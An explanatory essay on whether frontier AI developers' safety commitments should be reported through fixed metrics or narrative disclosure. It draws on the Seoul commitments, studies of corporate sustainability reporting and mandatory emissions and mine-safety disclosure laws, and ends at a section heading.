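# Fixed Metrics or Narrative Disclosure for Frontier AI Safety Commitments

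## What AI developers have promised and how their reports can be judged

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Since 2023 they have made a growing number of safety commitments, meaning public promises about how they will assess, limit or report severe risks from their models. These risks include help with building biological weapons, large cyberattacks, and models that act outside human control. Most of the promises are voluntary, and outsiders learn whether a company keeps them mainly from what the company publishes, so the form of its reports matters. A company can report figures and yes/no items that are the same for every company, describe its practices in its own words, or combine the two. Companies have faced the same choice in their sustainability reports since the late 1990s.

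### The Seoul commitments

On 21 May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen organisations had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu AI from China.

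*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived in AGORA, a collection of AI policy documents, has eight numbered paragraphs. Signatories promised to assess a model's risks throughout its life, including before release (paragraph I), and to set thresholds above which a severe risk would be intolerable unless they reduced it (II). They also promised to explain how they would keep risks below those thresholds (III) and what they would do if a model reached one (IV). In the extreme case, they would not develop or deploy the model. Paragraphs V and VI cover continued investment in this work and responsibility for it inside the company. To demonstrate this, each signatory was to publish a safety framework before the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. A safety framework is a developer's policy on which model capabilities are dangerous, how it tests for them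 and what it does when they appear.

In paragraph VII, the company promises to be publicly transparent about how it carries out its other commitments. It may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit", but it should still share the details with trusted parties such as its home government. Under paragraph VIII, it must also explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part in assessing its risks and its adherence to its own framework. The exception for risk makes sense because a full account of how a model helped a tester towards making a pathogen would also help others who wanted to make one. But the company alone decides whether an exception applies, and a reader who finds a gap in its report cannot tell whether the company withheld hazardous information or never ran the test.

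The commitments do not specify any figures to report or provide a template. The closest they come to a standard is a closing note on thresholds: "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." The signatories did not specify who should make that assessment.

Four more companies signed later: the Chinese developers 01.AI and MiniMax, and the American companies Magic and Nvidia. Of the twenty signatories, twelve had published a framework by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that studies dangerous capabilities in AI models. More than half of the frameworks dated from 2025, the year of the deadline, by the count in the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Of the other eight signatories, six have published nothing, according to METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*: 01.AI, Inflection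 AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM has summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung has published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts all eight as having broken their promise and notes that they include every Chinese signatory. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it, so publication by companies under that law is no longer much evidence of goodwill.

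In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside audits. President Trump called it "morally binding", but the government announced no means of enforcing it, as Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. In early December several of the same companies endorsed ten principles for responsible development, which LaCasse described in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*.

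The November declaration from Paris deals more directly with reporting. Its signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI, agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations "in a standardized format to ensure comparability", according to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). They did not define the format. Stanciuc noted in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026) that Google and Meta did not sign, and that the companies that did have no shared limits on acceptable risk.

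### One promise, three reports

Put simply, one promise in the Seoul text is to test models for dangerous capabilities before release. Suppose an invented company released four models last year and finished testing three of them beforehand. The fourth was a smaller version of a model that had already passed. The company released it six days before its tests ended, and those tests found nothing alarming.

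A *fixed metric*, or fixed indicator, is a quantity or yes/no item that someone defines in advance and every company reports in the same way. The company's entry would be:

> Models released: 4. Models with dangerous-capability tests completed before release: 3.

A *narrative disclosure* is a company's own prose account of its practices, with content and emphasis largely of its choosing. The same year might come out as:

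> Our models undergo rigorous testing by internal and external experts, and we learn from every launch.

A *structured narrative* is prose that must answer set questions or contain set elements. Here the questions might be which models the company released, when each round of testing ended, and why any model went out early. An answer:

> Three of our four models completed testing before release. We released Model D six days early. It is a smaller version of Model C, which passed the same tests in March, and our head of safety approved the exception.

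The figure shows that the test was late, which is hard to find in the free narrative. But readers can't tell from the figure whether this was a minor lapse or the much worse one of rushing out an untested flagship. The structured answer gives both the fact and the reason, although readers still have to decide whether to believe the company's explanation. A candid company could have put all of that into a free narrative too, but a less candid one can leave it out, and the two documents will look equally complete.

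Developers disagree about whether to define their thresholds with metrics or qualitative descriptions. METR found that xAI and Magic rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks, while most others do not. Microsoft defends qualitative thresholds as leaving room for judgement while the science is young. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, however, risk tiers should be "measurable".

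The free-prose sentence above is *boilerplate*, wording so general that it would be equally true of most companies. "We take safety seriously" is a clear example. *Comparability* is how well a reader can compare reports across companies or years. Reports can lack it even when they use numbers. For example, one developer might count a test as complete once an automated quiz has run, while another does so only after outside biologists have signed off. The second developer's "3 of 4" may then reflect more care than the first's "4 of 4".

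*Greenwashing* means presenting a company as more environmentally careful than it is, as when an oil company fills its annual report with photographs of wind farms that take up one per cent of its budget. The equivalent for AI safety is *safetywashing*. A developer might advertise the size of its safety team but leave out that the team has no say over releases. Both practices are hard to police, partly because neither requires a false statement.

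Figures have different weaknesses. One is *metric gaming*, which means improving a reported figure without improving what it is meant to measure. The invented company could reach four out of four next year by cutting its tests to a single afternoon, or by calling an early launch a "preview" that does not count as a release. *Goodhart's law*, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the broader observation that a measure tends to become less useful once rewards depend on it. If large customers bought only from developers with a perfect score, every developer would soon report one, and the figure would no longer distinguish between them. This can happen through gaming, but it can also happen without any trickery if staff concentrate on the tests that count and neglect the others.

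### Inputs, process and outcomes

An indicator can measure what a company puts in (staff, money), what it does (whether it ran a test on time) or what results (incidents, measured harm). For example, Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists five dated pledges by the six companies in the follow-up to the White House accord. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim to" hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance.

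The team and the auditor are inputs, and the roadmap, the standards and the meeting are parts of the process. Nothing on the list is an outcome. As Stan pointed out, the auditors also have no deadline for finishing, so a company could meet every December deadline before its auditor has started work.

Inputs are the easiest of the three to count but the least closely tied to safety, since a hundred people can do poor work. Process indicators reflect more of what developers do, but they usually show whether a step was taken, not whether it was done well. Outcomes are what people care about, but they are nearly useless for measuring safety against catastrophic risks because the events are so rare.

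A count of past catastrophes does little to distinguish a careful company from a careless one. Suppose each release carries a 0.1 per cent chance of a catastrophe at the careful company and a 1 per cent chance at the careless one. If releases are independent, the chance of a clean record after *n* of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the chance of a catastrophe per release. After twenty releases, the careful company has a 98 per cent chance of a clean record and the careless one has an 82 per cent chance, so both would usually report zero catastrophes. Even a company with a 14 per cent risk per release would get through twenty releases without a catastrophe about one time in twenty.

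Less serious incidents happen often enough to count, but a developer that monitors its models closely will log more of them than one that does not. A low count may therefore reflect safe models or poor monitoring.

### Five questions for any report

Five questions help readers judge such reports, whether on carbon or AI. Readers can try them on a simple yes/no item from the Seoul commitments: "has the company published a safety framework?"

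The report's twelve yeses and eight noes only partly separate careful companies from careless ones. METR found thresholds for dangerous capabilities in only nine of the twelve frameworks, and conditions for halting development in eight. Cohere's framework has neither and concentrates on harms such as malware and discriminatory outputs, yet it gets the same yes as Anthropic's. (The Seoul text lets companies define thresholds by means other than capabilities, so a missing capability threshold does not automatically break a promise.) Showing these differences requires much more detailed grading. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), for example, grades twelve developers on 65 criteria each.

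*Can it be compared?* One-word answers are about as easy to compare across companies as reporting gets, though someone still had to decide which answer to give IBM and Samsung. Comparison over time is harder because the Seoul signatories kept the right to change their approach as the science develops, provided they publish their reasons. One company's frameworks from two different years may therefore use different thresholds for what counts as dangerous.

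One way to judge a safety commitment is by how easily a company can appear to keep it without doing so. In the economics of signalling, a signal separates careful companies from careless ones only if the reward for sending it is greater than what it costs the careful company but smaller than what it costs the careless one. Writing a safety framework fails this test because drafting costs both about the same. Following one might pass, since a company that has cut corners has more to lose from stopping a launch.

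An outside audit looks harder to fake, but that depends on the auditor. Desai (2026) argues in *Schellman CEO* that two developers could honour the same pledge with very different rigour, because the White House accord does not specify who may audit or what independence requires. Her firm sells such assessments and would gain from stricter rules, but her example is fair. In it, a firm helps to design a developer's controls, then reviews them under a narrow scope and issues a favourable report.

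Anyone can see whether a company has published a framework on its website, but it is harder to tell whether the company follows it. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites a study in which AI companies had kept earlier voluntary promises unevenly. They did best on marking AI-generated content, for instance with watermarks, and worst on securing model weights, the files a thief would need to copy a model. One reason may be that outsiders can look for a watermark but cannot inspect a company's servers.

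The usual remedy is *assurance*, a check of the report by a party independent of the company that wrote it. Assurance is still inconsistent. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had become fuller but sometimes lacked genuinely independent audits. Without assurance, outsiders depend on leaks. Duball describes how the *New York Times*, which had seen company emails, reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about model security. Those concerns came months before the hack of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, which set off the autumn's round of promises.

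Fixed metrics are weakest at catching dangers nobody anticipated, because their designers can include only what they have thought of. Most frameworks cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Only some developers also evaluate whether a model can manipulate people on a large scale or deceive the company that built it. A developer that noticed something strange outside all of these categories would have no place to report it in a table of fixed metrics. It could describe the finding in prose, but only if it chose to. A set question, such as what the year's tests turned up that the testers did not expect, takes away some of that choice, because readers can at least see when a company has left the answer blank.

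## Corporate sustainability reports from 1998 to 2023

A sustainability report is a company's public account of its effects on the environment and on people, such as emissions, water use and worker injuries. For most of the period since the late 1990s, American companies largely decided for themselves whether to publish one and what to put in it. Supporters hoped the reports would help campaigners hold companies to account for harms that regulation did not cover, and help investors see risks that financial accounts left out. Critics dismissed them as marketing. Neither side had much evidence, because reading thousands of differently arranged documents took too much work.

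Kim, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Sustainability Disclosures Disclose?*, used large language models to read more than 15,000 documents from over 2,100 companies in the Russell 3000, an index of the largest companies on American stock markets. The documents run from 1998 to 2023 and cover more than 11,000 company-years (one company in one year).

### How the models scored a report

There is no agreed measure of a good sustainability report. Kim's *What Sustainability Disclosures Actually Disclose* therefore turns the usual complaints into four features that a model can detect in each sentence: specificity, quantitative evidence, promotional language and negative news, meaning news that was against the company's interest to publish. The paper calls promotional language "fluff" and bases the category on puffery, the legal term for sales talk too vague for anyone to rely on.

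The invented sentence "In March our Ohio plant spilled 300 litres of solvent into a storm drain" is specific, contains a quantity, and is bad news. "We replaced the coal boiler at our Ohio plant" is specific but has no quantity. Trellis' *More fluff in sustainability reports, study finds* gives "Our aim is to be a leader in the industry" as an example of fluff. The fluff ratio is the share of a report's sentences that are fluff.

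The models also extracted basic facts that companies present inconsistently: the period a document covers, whether an outside party checked it, which reporting frameworks the company followed, and how many data tables and figures the document contains.

All these scores are proxies, and the team does not know which qualities matter most to which readers. A model can score only what a company wrote, so a report could do well on all four measures and still leave out the company's worst problem.

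### GRI, SASB and TCFD

In this field, a reporting framework is a published set of topics and figures that a company can commit to covering. It is unrelated to an AI developer's safety framework. Three reporting frameworks directly govern what goes into a report.

The Global Reporting Initiative (GRI) covers a company's effects on the world as well as the world's effects on the company's finances, a scope known as double materiality. The Sustainability Accounting Standards Board (SASB) wrote industry-specific standards for investors on issues likely to affect a company's finances. The Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD) also wrote for investors, but only about climate. The Financial Stability Board, an international body backed by the G20 governments, set up the task force in 2015, according to InvestmentNews' *More companies embrace climate risk disclosure than actually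 do it*. The task force issued eleven recommendations in 2017, organised under four themes that *Understanding climate-related disclosures of UK financial institutions* lists as governance, strategy, risk management, and metrics and targets. The International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB) has since taken over SASB and the TCFD framework, as Accounting Today's *Sustainability reports getting fluffier* notes.

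### More reports, with less in them

Kim and her co-authors found five patterns, one of which is that reporting became normal. The number of reports and the use of frameworks both surged after 2015. The share of S&P 500 companies that published reports rose from under 20 per cent in 2011 to nearly 99 per cent in 2023. Reports also grew much longer, and more companies paid for outside assurance. Leading American companies were still publishing in 2026 despite political scrutiny and changes in regulation, according to Sustainability Online's *Top US companies maintain sustainability reporting despite regulatory and political shifts* (2026).

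Companies also adopted new reporting frameworks but rarely dropped old ones. Most companies that used any framework used several. By 2022, more than 80 per cent of the reports that followed GRI also followed SASB.

Over the same years the average report became less specific, less quantitative and fluffier, with quantitative content falling most after 2015. Thin reports from newcomers contributed to the decline, but the team found that reports from companies that had first reported in 2015 or earlier also became less specific and less quantitative. The growth in fluff owes more to the newcomers, since Trellis reports that early starters have lately published relatively less of it.

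The decline among established reporters is hard to reconcile with the idea that companies get better at reporting with experience. Companies that have reported for longer do write more concrete reports, with more tables and more bad news. But most of that advantage disappeared once the team compared each company with its own past and removed the trend common to all companies in a given year. The advantage mostly reflected differences between companies that started early and those that started late. Companies still improved a little in their first few years, mainly by using less fluff and more tables, and their reports became slightly more specific.

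Kim and colleagues conclude that reports became "less informative". That may be too strong, because the fluff ratio is a share of sentences and the quantitative measure is a density, so neither measures the total amount of information. Suppose a company's report grows from 100 sentences, 40 of them with a figure, to 300 sentences, 90 of them with a figure. The density falls from 40 to 30 per cent, yet the report has more than twice as many sentences with figures. The accounting scholar Maximilian Müller told Trellis that companies that disclose more data need more text to explain their methods and assumptions. He worries that hard information becomes difficult to find, not that it disappears. The study is good evidence that reports became more diluted, but weaker evidence that they contained less information overall.

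A much larger study, of annual reports rather than sustainability reports, supports the same conclusion. *The Evolution of ESG Disclosure*, a post by Yan Lin and three co-authors for the European Corporate Governance Institute (ECGI), describes their analysis of over 210,000 annual reports by 24,271 listed companies in 30 countries. (ESG stands for environmental, social and governance.) Between 2001 and 2020, the passages on environmental and social matters grew more than sixfold, to a median of over 1,700 words. Boilerplate rose from 3.6 to 12.5 per cent of these passages, and the share of specific information fell slightly.

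Lin and her co-authors attribute most of the added length to boilerplate, but their own percentages do not support this. In a report with the median length and those shares of boilerplate, boilerplate would account for about 200 of the roughly 1,400 added words. Unless their measure misses most of the boilerplate, companies also added a lot of other text.

### Did the frameworks help?

Kim's remaining pattern concerns what happened to reports when companies adopted a framework. The clearest associations were these:

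| Framework | Higher among adopters | Lower among adopters |
|---|---|---|
| GRI | Data tables | Quantitative density |
| SASB | None clear | Fluff, quantitative density |
| TCFD | Negative news | Fluff |

These associations do not establish that adopting SASB changed the reports. The team used difference-in-differences, comparing the change in each adopter's reports with the change over the same years at companies that had not yet adopted the framework. This method removes fixed differences between companies and trends they all share, but not other changes at a company around the time of adoption. For example, a new head of sustainability might adopt SASB and cut the slogans in the same month, and the cleaner prose would look like an effect of SASB.

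The lower quantitative density under GRI seems surprising because the framework specifies figures to report. Adopters may have moved numbers from sentences into tables, which the team counted separately. If so, part of the apparent decline comes from a change in layout.

Kim also considers whether companies adopted the frameworks just for appearance. In support of this, few companies dropped GRI, which serves a wider public, when the investor-focused SASB and TCFD arrived. But the three frameworks are associated with different changes in report content, even though many companies use all of them, and this would probably not happen if companies adopted them only for appearance.

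Lin and her co-authors reached a more favourable view. In their data, companies that adopted voluntary frameworks used less boilerplate and gave more specific information. They too warn that these companies may already have wanted to report better. Because neither study rules out this selection effect, a framework's name on a report is weak evidence of the report's quality.

### ClimateBERT and the companies that endorsed TCFD

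An earlier project tested a single framework, the TCFD, more closely. In *Cheap talk and cherry-picking*, Bingler et al. (2022) adapted the language model BERT to find climate-related financial information and sort it into the four TCFD themes. They trained the resulting model, ClimateBERT, on more than 17,000 hand-labelled sentences about climate risk and more than 300,000 general sentences from annual reports.

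Bingler, Kraus and Leippold then ran it on six years of annual reports from more than 800 companies that publicly supported the TCFD. They included reports from before 2017, when the recommendations came out, as a baseline. By 2020, disclosure had risen by only about 1.9 percentage points. Most of the increase was in governance and risk management, where a company can describe its committees and procedures. Disclosure on strategy and on metrics and targets stayed particularly low outside energy and utilities. Investors need those two themes most, to judge how exposed a company is and whether it has a workable plan.

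The task force's own review had found a rise of 6.0 percentage points, but it measured something slightly different. It judged, yes or no, whether companies provided each disclosure, and it included companies that had not endorsed the recommendations. ClimateBERT measured how much of the annual reporting dealt with the TCFD themes. A company that adds one sentence on board oversight can go from a no to a yes in the task force's review while hardly changing how much it discloses. The gap between the two results is therefore consistent with the researchers' suspicion that many supporters rearranged existing material under new headings.

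In a follow-up, Bingler, Kraus and colleagues used ClimateBERT to separate specific climate commitments from vague ones in 14,584 annual reports from the 1,543 companies in the MSCI World Index, which covers large companies in rich countries. Their "cheap talk index" is the number of vague commitments divided by the number of all commitments. From 2010 to 2020, climate commitments grew by nearly 20 per cent, while vague commitments grew by almost 80 per cent relative to specific ones. Financial companies made 150 per cent more commitments and had over 60 per cent more cheap talk.

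Support for the TCFD was associated with more cheap talk in this study, whereas TCFD adoption was associated with less fluff in Kim's data. Both findings may be right, because the studies measured different things. Bingler and her co-authors counted vague climate promises in annual reports around the world, while Kim's team counted promotional sentences of every kind in American sustainability documents. Publicly supporting the TCFD also takes little effort compared with aligning a report with it, and more than 2,000 companies and associations had declared their support by the time of the first ClimateBERT study.

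The follow-up also found that cheap talk fell among companies that Climate Action 100+, a group of investors, had chosen to pressure over their emissions. These companies had not volunteered, and they faced specific shareholders who could ask again if the first answer was vague.

### Why silence should be costly

Economists have an argument, called *unravelling*, that companies can be expected to disclose everything even if no law requires it. Suppose five companies have environmental records that range from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). Readers know the range but not which company has which score, and each company can prove its own score at no cost.

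If all five companies stay silent, readers can only assume that each scores the average, 3, so the company with a 5 gains by disclosing. The remaining four average 2.5, so the company with a 4 gains by disclosing too. That lowers the silent group's average to 2, so the company with a 3 discloses. The last two average 1.5, so the company with a 2 also discloses. Only the company with a 1 stays silent, and readers correctly infer its score.

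In general, a company discloses when its quality is higher than the average that readers expect of silent companies. As long as the silent companies differ in quality, the best of them is above their average and has a reason to disclose. The process stops early if disclosing loses a company reputation or money. If proving a score loses it the equivalent of 0.6 points, the company with a 2 stays silent, because disclosure would gain it only 0.5.

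*Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) sets out the conditions: the information must be verifiable and easy to disclose, and readers must be suspicious enough of silence. Its experiment tested the last condition with 324 people in a laboratory. One player saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either reveal it truthfully or say nothing. The other player then guessed the number. The first player earned more when the guess was high, and the second when it was accurate. About 95 per cent of players with a 4 or 5 revealed it, as the theory predicts. Most players with a 2 hid it, which earned them more because the guessers guessed too high when the number was hidden.

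Over 45 rounds, the players reached the predicted result only when they swapped roles and learned the true number after every round. People who read corporate reports seldom get such feedback. They may find out what a silent company was hiding only years later, or never. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) reviewed research on healthcare, education and finance and found that unravelling also often fails in practice.

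The argument explains the surge in sustainability reports quite well. Anyone can check in a minute whether a company has published one, and once most of its rivals have, a company without one looks as if it has something to hide. A thin report also costs little to produce. The pressure got companies to publish a report, but it didn't push them to publish more than a thin one.

The chain above fails when readers disagree about what a report should contain, because it starts with a company that every reader would recognise as the best. Suppose one company publishes precise emissions figures but nothing about working conditions at its suppliers, and another does the reverse. Readers who care about different things will rank them differently, so there is no agreed best company to start the process. Readers also have to notice an omission before they can punish it, and in a hundred-page report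 with no set contents, few will notice that a figure for injuries at suppliers is missing.

Philip Bond and Yao Zeng show in *Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) that uncertainty about what an audience wants can make silence the sensible choice. The same reasoning applies to a company that spends unusually heavily on cutting emissions and does not know who will read its disclosure. Suppose an investor who likes such spending would value the company at 10 after disclosure, and one who dislikes it would value it at 2. If the company stays silent, both would value it at about 6, which a company that dislikes risk prefers to the chance of either 10 or 2.

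Bond and Zeng add that uncertainty alone would not keep companies silent. If companies cared only about the average outcome, they could still be ranked by how much they expected to gain from disclosure, and the chain of disclosure would start again. When companies face uncertainty and also dislike risk, those with middling information disclose and those at either extreme stay silent. A silent company might therefore be unusually good or unusually bad, so readers can't assume that it is hiding bad news.

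Companies may also dislike being compared. Hotz and Xiao (2006), in *Strategic Information Disclosure*, show that even a maker of high-quality goods can lose by proving their quality, if buyers then see its goods and a rival's as close substitutes and choose on price. Their model is about products, but it suggests one reason good performers might not push for reports that are easy to compare.

### Rules and standards

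Kim and her co-authors describe the split between publishing and content using the legal distinction between rules and standards. A *rule*, such as a speed limit of 50, fixes in advance what counts as compliance. A *standard*, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care, states an aim and leaves compliance to be judged later. (GRI and SASB call their documents "standards" even where they contain rules.) Publishing a report and naming a framework are rule-like matters, while how specific, quantitative and frank about bad news the report should be is a standard-like one.

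On this account, reputation enforces rules much better than standards. If a campaigner says that a company has no report, the company can hardly argue. If the campaigner says that the report is too vague, the company can reply that it is as specific as its rivals' reports, or that the topic is hard to put into figures. Kim says reputational enforcement then has "less to grab onto". The team did not directly test this interpretation of the five patterns, but it explains why companies moved so fast on publishing reports and stalled on their content. It would also explain the success of Climate Action 100+, if its investors told companies fairly precisely what they wanted.

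The Seoul commitments have the same split. The promise to publish a safety framework is rule-like, and most signatories kept it. The text did not say how specific a framework had to be, and the companies' frameworks differed on this. Fixed questions, such as those in the G7 questionnaire for AI companies, narrow the choice of topics but do not define a good answer.

### The case for narrative reporting

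Kim and her co-authors suggest that the years of voluntary prose still brought new topics to light and let companies try out measures that others could later turn into rules. The ISSB drew on SASB's voluntary standards for its two disclosure standards, IFRS S1 and S2, which governments are now adopting into law.

Lin's data give this defence some support. In the early 2000s, companies wrote a lot about product quality and customer service in the social parts of their annual reports. In the 2010s, climate change and the treatment of employees dominated. A fixed list drawn up in 2001 from what companies then thought important would probably have given too little space to carbon. But the same freedom also lets companies drop awkward topics. Mentions of product quality fell sharply, and ECGI's contributors suspect that companies were following public fashion.

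It is unclear how much the later reporting standards depended on twenty-five years of narrative disclosure. Greenhouse gas emissions can be measured in tonnes, so regulators did not have to wait for every company to find its own way of describing them. The case for narrative disclosure is stronger for newer topics where nobody yet knows what to measure.

GRI already requires companies to state whether a report is "in accordance with" its standards or "with reference to" them, so readers can check a claim of alignment that would otherwise be vague. Kim recommends that other standard-setters require similar wording and that companies release their tables in machine-readable form, neither of which needs a law.

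Evidence on whether mandatory reporting improves disclosure is mixed. Across the thirty countries Lin studied, the quality of disclosure tended to drop when it became mandatory, perhaps because reluctant companies did the minimum and recycled old text. France looks like a counterexample. In 2016 it introduced detailed mandatory climate-risk reporting for large financial institutions, and by 2020 French disclosure was fuller overall and much stronger on strategy and on metrics and targets, according to Bingler and colleagues. This is only one country, and French companies may differ in other ways, but the result may also reflect the law itself, which was more detailed than a general duty to report on sustainability. After their second study, Bingler and colleagues concluded that even mandatory TCFD reporting would be too imprecise for investors without further standardisation. A company can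 meet a general duty to publish with boilerplate, which is much harder to do when the law requires a figure for its emissions.

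## Mandatory emissions figures and mine-safety records

Some laws require every company they cover to publish the same metric. Researchers have studied three closely: a British rule on carbon emissions, an American programme for industrial plants and an American rule on mine safety. These laws seem to have changed companies' conduct as well as their reporting. After each took effect, the companies or sites it covered cut their emissions, safety violations or injuries by roughly 8 to 13 per cent compared with similar ones it did not cover.

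### Difference-in-differences

Emissions change for many reasons, so a drop after a new law does not show that the law caused it. All three studies address this with *difference-in-differences*, the method Kim's team applied to reporting frameworks.

Suppose the average British factory emitted 200,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year before a reporting law and 180,000 tonnes after it, a fall of 10 per cent. Over the same years, the average French factory, which faced no reporting law, went from 300,000 to 294,000 tonnes, a fall of 2 per cent. Something other than the law, such as cheaper gas, presumably cut emissions by about 2 per cent in both countries. The law's estimated effect is the difference between the two falls, which is 10 − 2 = 8 percentage points.

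An analyst who looked only at Britain would credit the law with the whole 10 per cent. One who compared the two countries only after the law would credit it with a gap of 114,000 tonnes, though most of that gap existed beforehand.

The method assumes that British emissions would have followed the French trend without the law. Nobody can observe that, so researchers check whether the two groups moved together in earlier years. Even if they did, another change in the same year could distort the result, as in Kim's study.

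### Carbon figures in British annual reports

Since autumn 2013, British companies listed on a major stock exchange have had to state their greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. They report Scope 1 emissions, which come from the fuel they burn and the facilities they run, and Scope 2 emissions, which come from generating the electricity and heat they buy. They also report emissions relative to a measure of activity, such as sales, and repeat the previous year's figures.

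*The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) compared 24 of these companies with about a hundred listed companies elsewhere in the European Union from 2009 to 2018. The emissions figures came from a public register, not the annual reports. Large factories in the EU's emissions trading system already had to send verified Scope 1 figures to this register, so the researchers could add up each company's sites and use the same measurements before and after the law.

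The British companies' emissions fell by about 8 per cent relative to the others. Emissions per euro of production cost fell by about 13 per cent, so a drop in output does not explain the result. Profit margins showed no clear change.

British companies' emissions dropped as soon as the law applied, but after about two years the two groups converged again. Perhaps the British companies had only made cheap improvements earlier than their rivals did.

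The size of the effect is uncertain too. The team's earlier draft, *The Impact of Carbon Disclosure Mandates on Emissions and Financial Operating Performance* (2020), estimated it at 14 to 18 per cent. Jouvenot and Krueger (2019), in *Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosure*, found about 16 per cent for the same law, but they relied on voluntarily reported emissions and outside estimates. The verified data are more trustworthy, but they leave out factories outside Europe, to which a company could have moved production. A factory can also lower its Scope 1 figure by closing its own generator and buying electricity instead. The same law also introduced other environmental reporting duties, which may have contributed to the fall.

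### Emissions from American plants

The American programme covers individual plants. In 2010 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began requiring large industrial sites to measure and report their greenhouse gas emissions. More than 6,200 sites, responsible for about half of the country's emissions, took part in the first year. The EPA first published the figures in January 2012, and most of these sites had never disclosed their emissions before.

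Tomar (2023), in *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking*, compared the American plants with Canadian ones, which had been reporting publicly since 2004. After publication, emissions at the American plants fell by 7.9 per cent relative to the Canadian plants.

The delay before publication helped him separate the effect of measuring emissions from the effect of publishing them. He found no clear change while plants were only measuring and reporting privately to the EPA. This part of the study is weaker because nobody had recorded the plants' emissions before 2010, so he had to estimate them from the plants' carbon monoxide. The plausible range runs from a fall of 3 per cent to a rise of 11 per cent, so measurement alone may have had a small effect.

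Tomar argues that plant managers used the published data for benchmarking, or comparing their plants with their rivals'. His best evidence again comes from timing. During 2012, managers could see everyone's figures for 2010 but not yet those for 2011. Plants that looked carbon-intensive next to their peers in the 2010 data cut their emissions more in 2012. The 2011 data were more recent but did not predict the cuts, which is hard to explain unless managers were reading the published figures. The data were also detailed enough for an engineer to use, often covering a single boiler or furnace.

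He found no strong evidence of pressure from investors, customers or the general public. The cuts were about 5 percentage points larger in states whose senators tended to support climate bills, which suggests that companies were worried about future regulation. If so, disclosing the same figures may lead to smaller cuts when regulation looks unlikely.

The programme may not survive. In September 2025 EPA proposed permanently ending the reporting duty for 46 categories of emitter, according to its *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025* (2026). It then postponed the next reports to 30 October 2026 and expected to finalise the repeal by then, as Chemnick (2026) reported in *EPA delays greenhouse gas reporting requirement*. About 8,200 large emitters were reporting to the programme at the time.

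### Mine-safety records

In April 2010, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Congress responded with a section in the Dodd-Frank Act, a law mostly about banks. The section requires mine owners registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to include their safety records in their financial reports. These records cover deaths, proposed fines and inspectors' citations for serious safety violations. If an inspector finds an imminent danger, the owner must file a separate notice within four business days.

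All of this information was already public. The mine-safety regulator had been posting inspection results, violations and injuries on its website since 2000, usually within a day of an inspection. The law changed only where the records appeared and who had to compile them.

Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2016), in *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports*, studied the effect of placing mine-safety records in financial reports. They compared about 2,700 mines whose owners had to report with about 23,500 whose owners were not registered with the SEC. After the law took effect, citations per inspection hour fell by 11 per cent and injuries by 13 per cent at the mines whose owners had to report, relative to the others.

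Placement may have mattered because the website often listed a mine under a subsidiary or joint venture, so investors had to work out which publicly traded company owned it. The financial reports gave totals for all of each owner's mines, and investors and journalists were already reading those reports. Senior executives also had to certify the reports every quarter, which may have drawn their attention to safety.

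Share prices give some support to the investor explanation. Before the law, they barely moved when the regulator posted an imminent-danger order on its website. Once companies also had to file a notice, the average share price fell by 0.7 per cent over the five trading days after an order, though the statistical evidence for this is fairly weak. Mutual funds also reduced their holdings in quarters when a company filed such a notice.

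Minor citations, which companies did not have to publish, fell too, so the decline probably wasn't just a result of inspectors becoming more lenient once a citation had to appear in a financial report. The injury figures count only deaths, permanent disabilities and injuries that kept someone off work for at least a week, all of which are difficult to hide.

Public anger after the disaster could also explain the improvement, if it put more pressure on listed companies than on private ones. Christensen and his co-authors checked this against a 2006 law that followed an earlier mining disaster and applied to every mine. The two groups responded to that law in much the same way, which makes this explanation less likely. Safety improved, but coal mines covered by the Dodd-Frank rule also produced about 7 per cent less coal per hour worked, which cost them roughly 0.9 per cent of revenue.

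The British carbon law worked similarly, since it required annual reports to include totals that a determined reader could already have calculated. This suggests that a reporting rule for AI developers could be useful even if it revealed nothing new. Release dates, test results and policy changes are often scattered across blog posts and long technical documents. A table in a developer's annual report could list each model's release date beside the date its safety tests ended, and the chief executive could sign it.

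### Would figures on AI safety work the same way?

The three cases had several advantages that AI safety has only in part.

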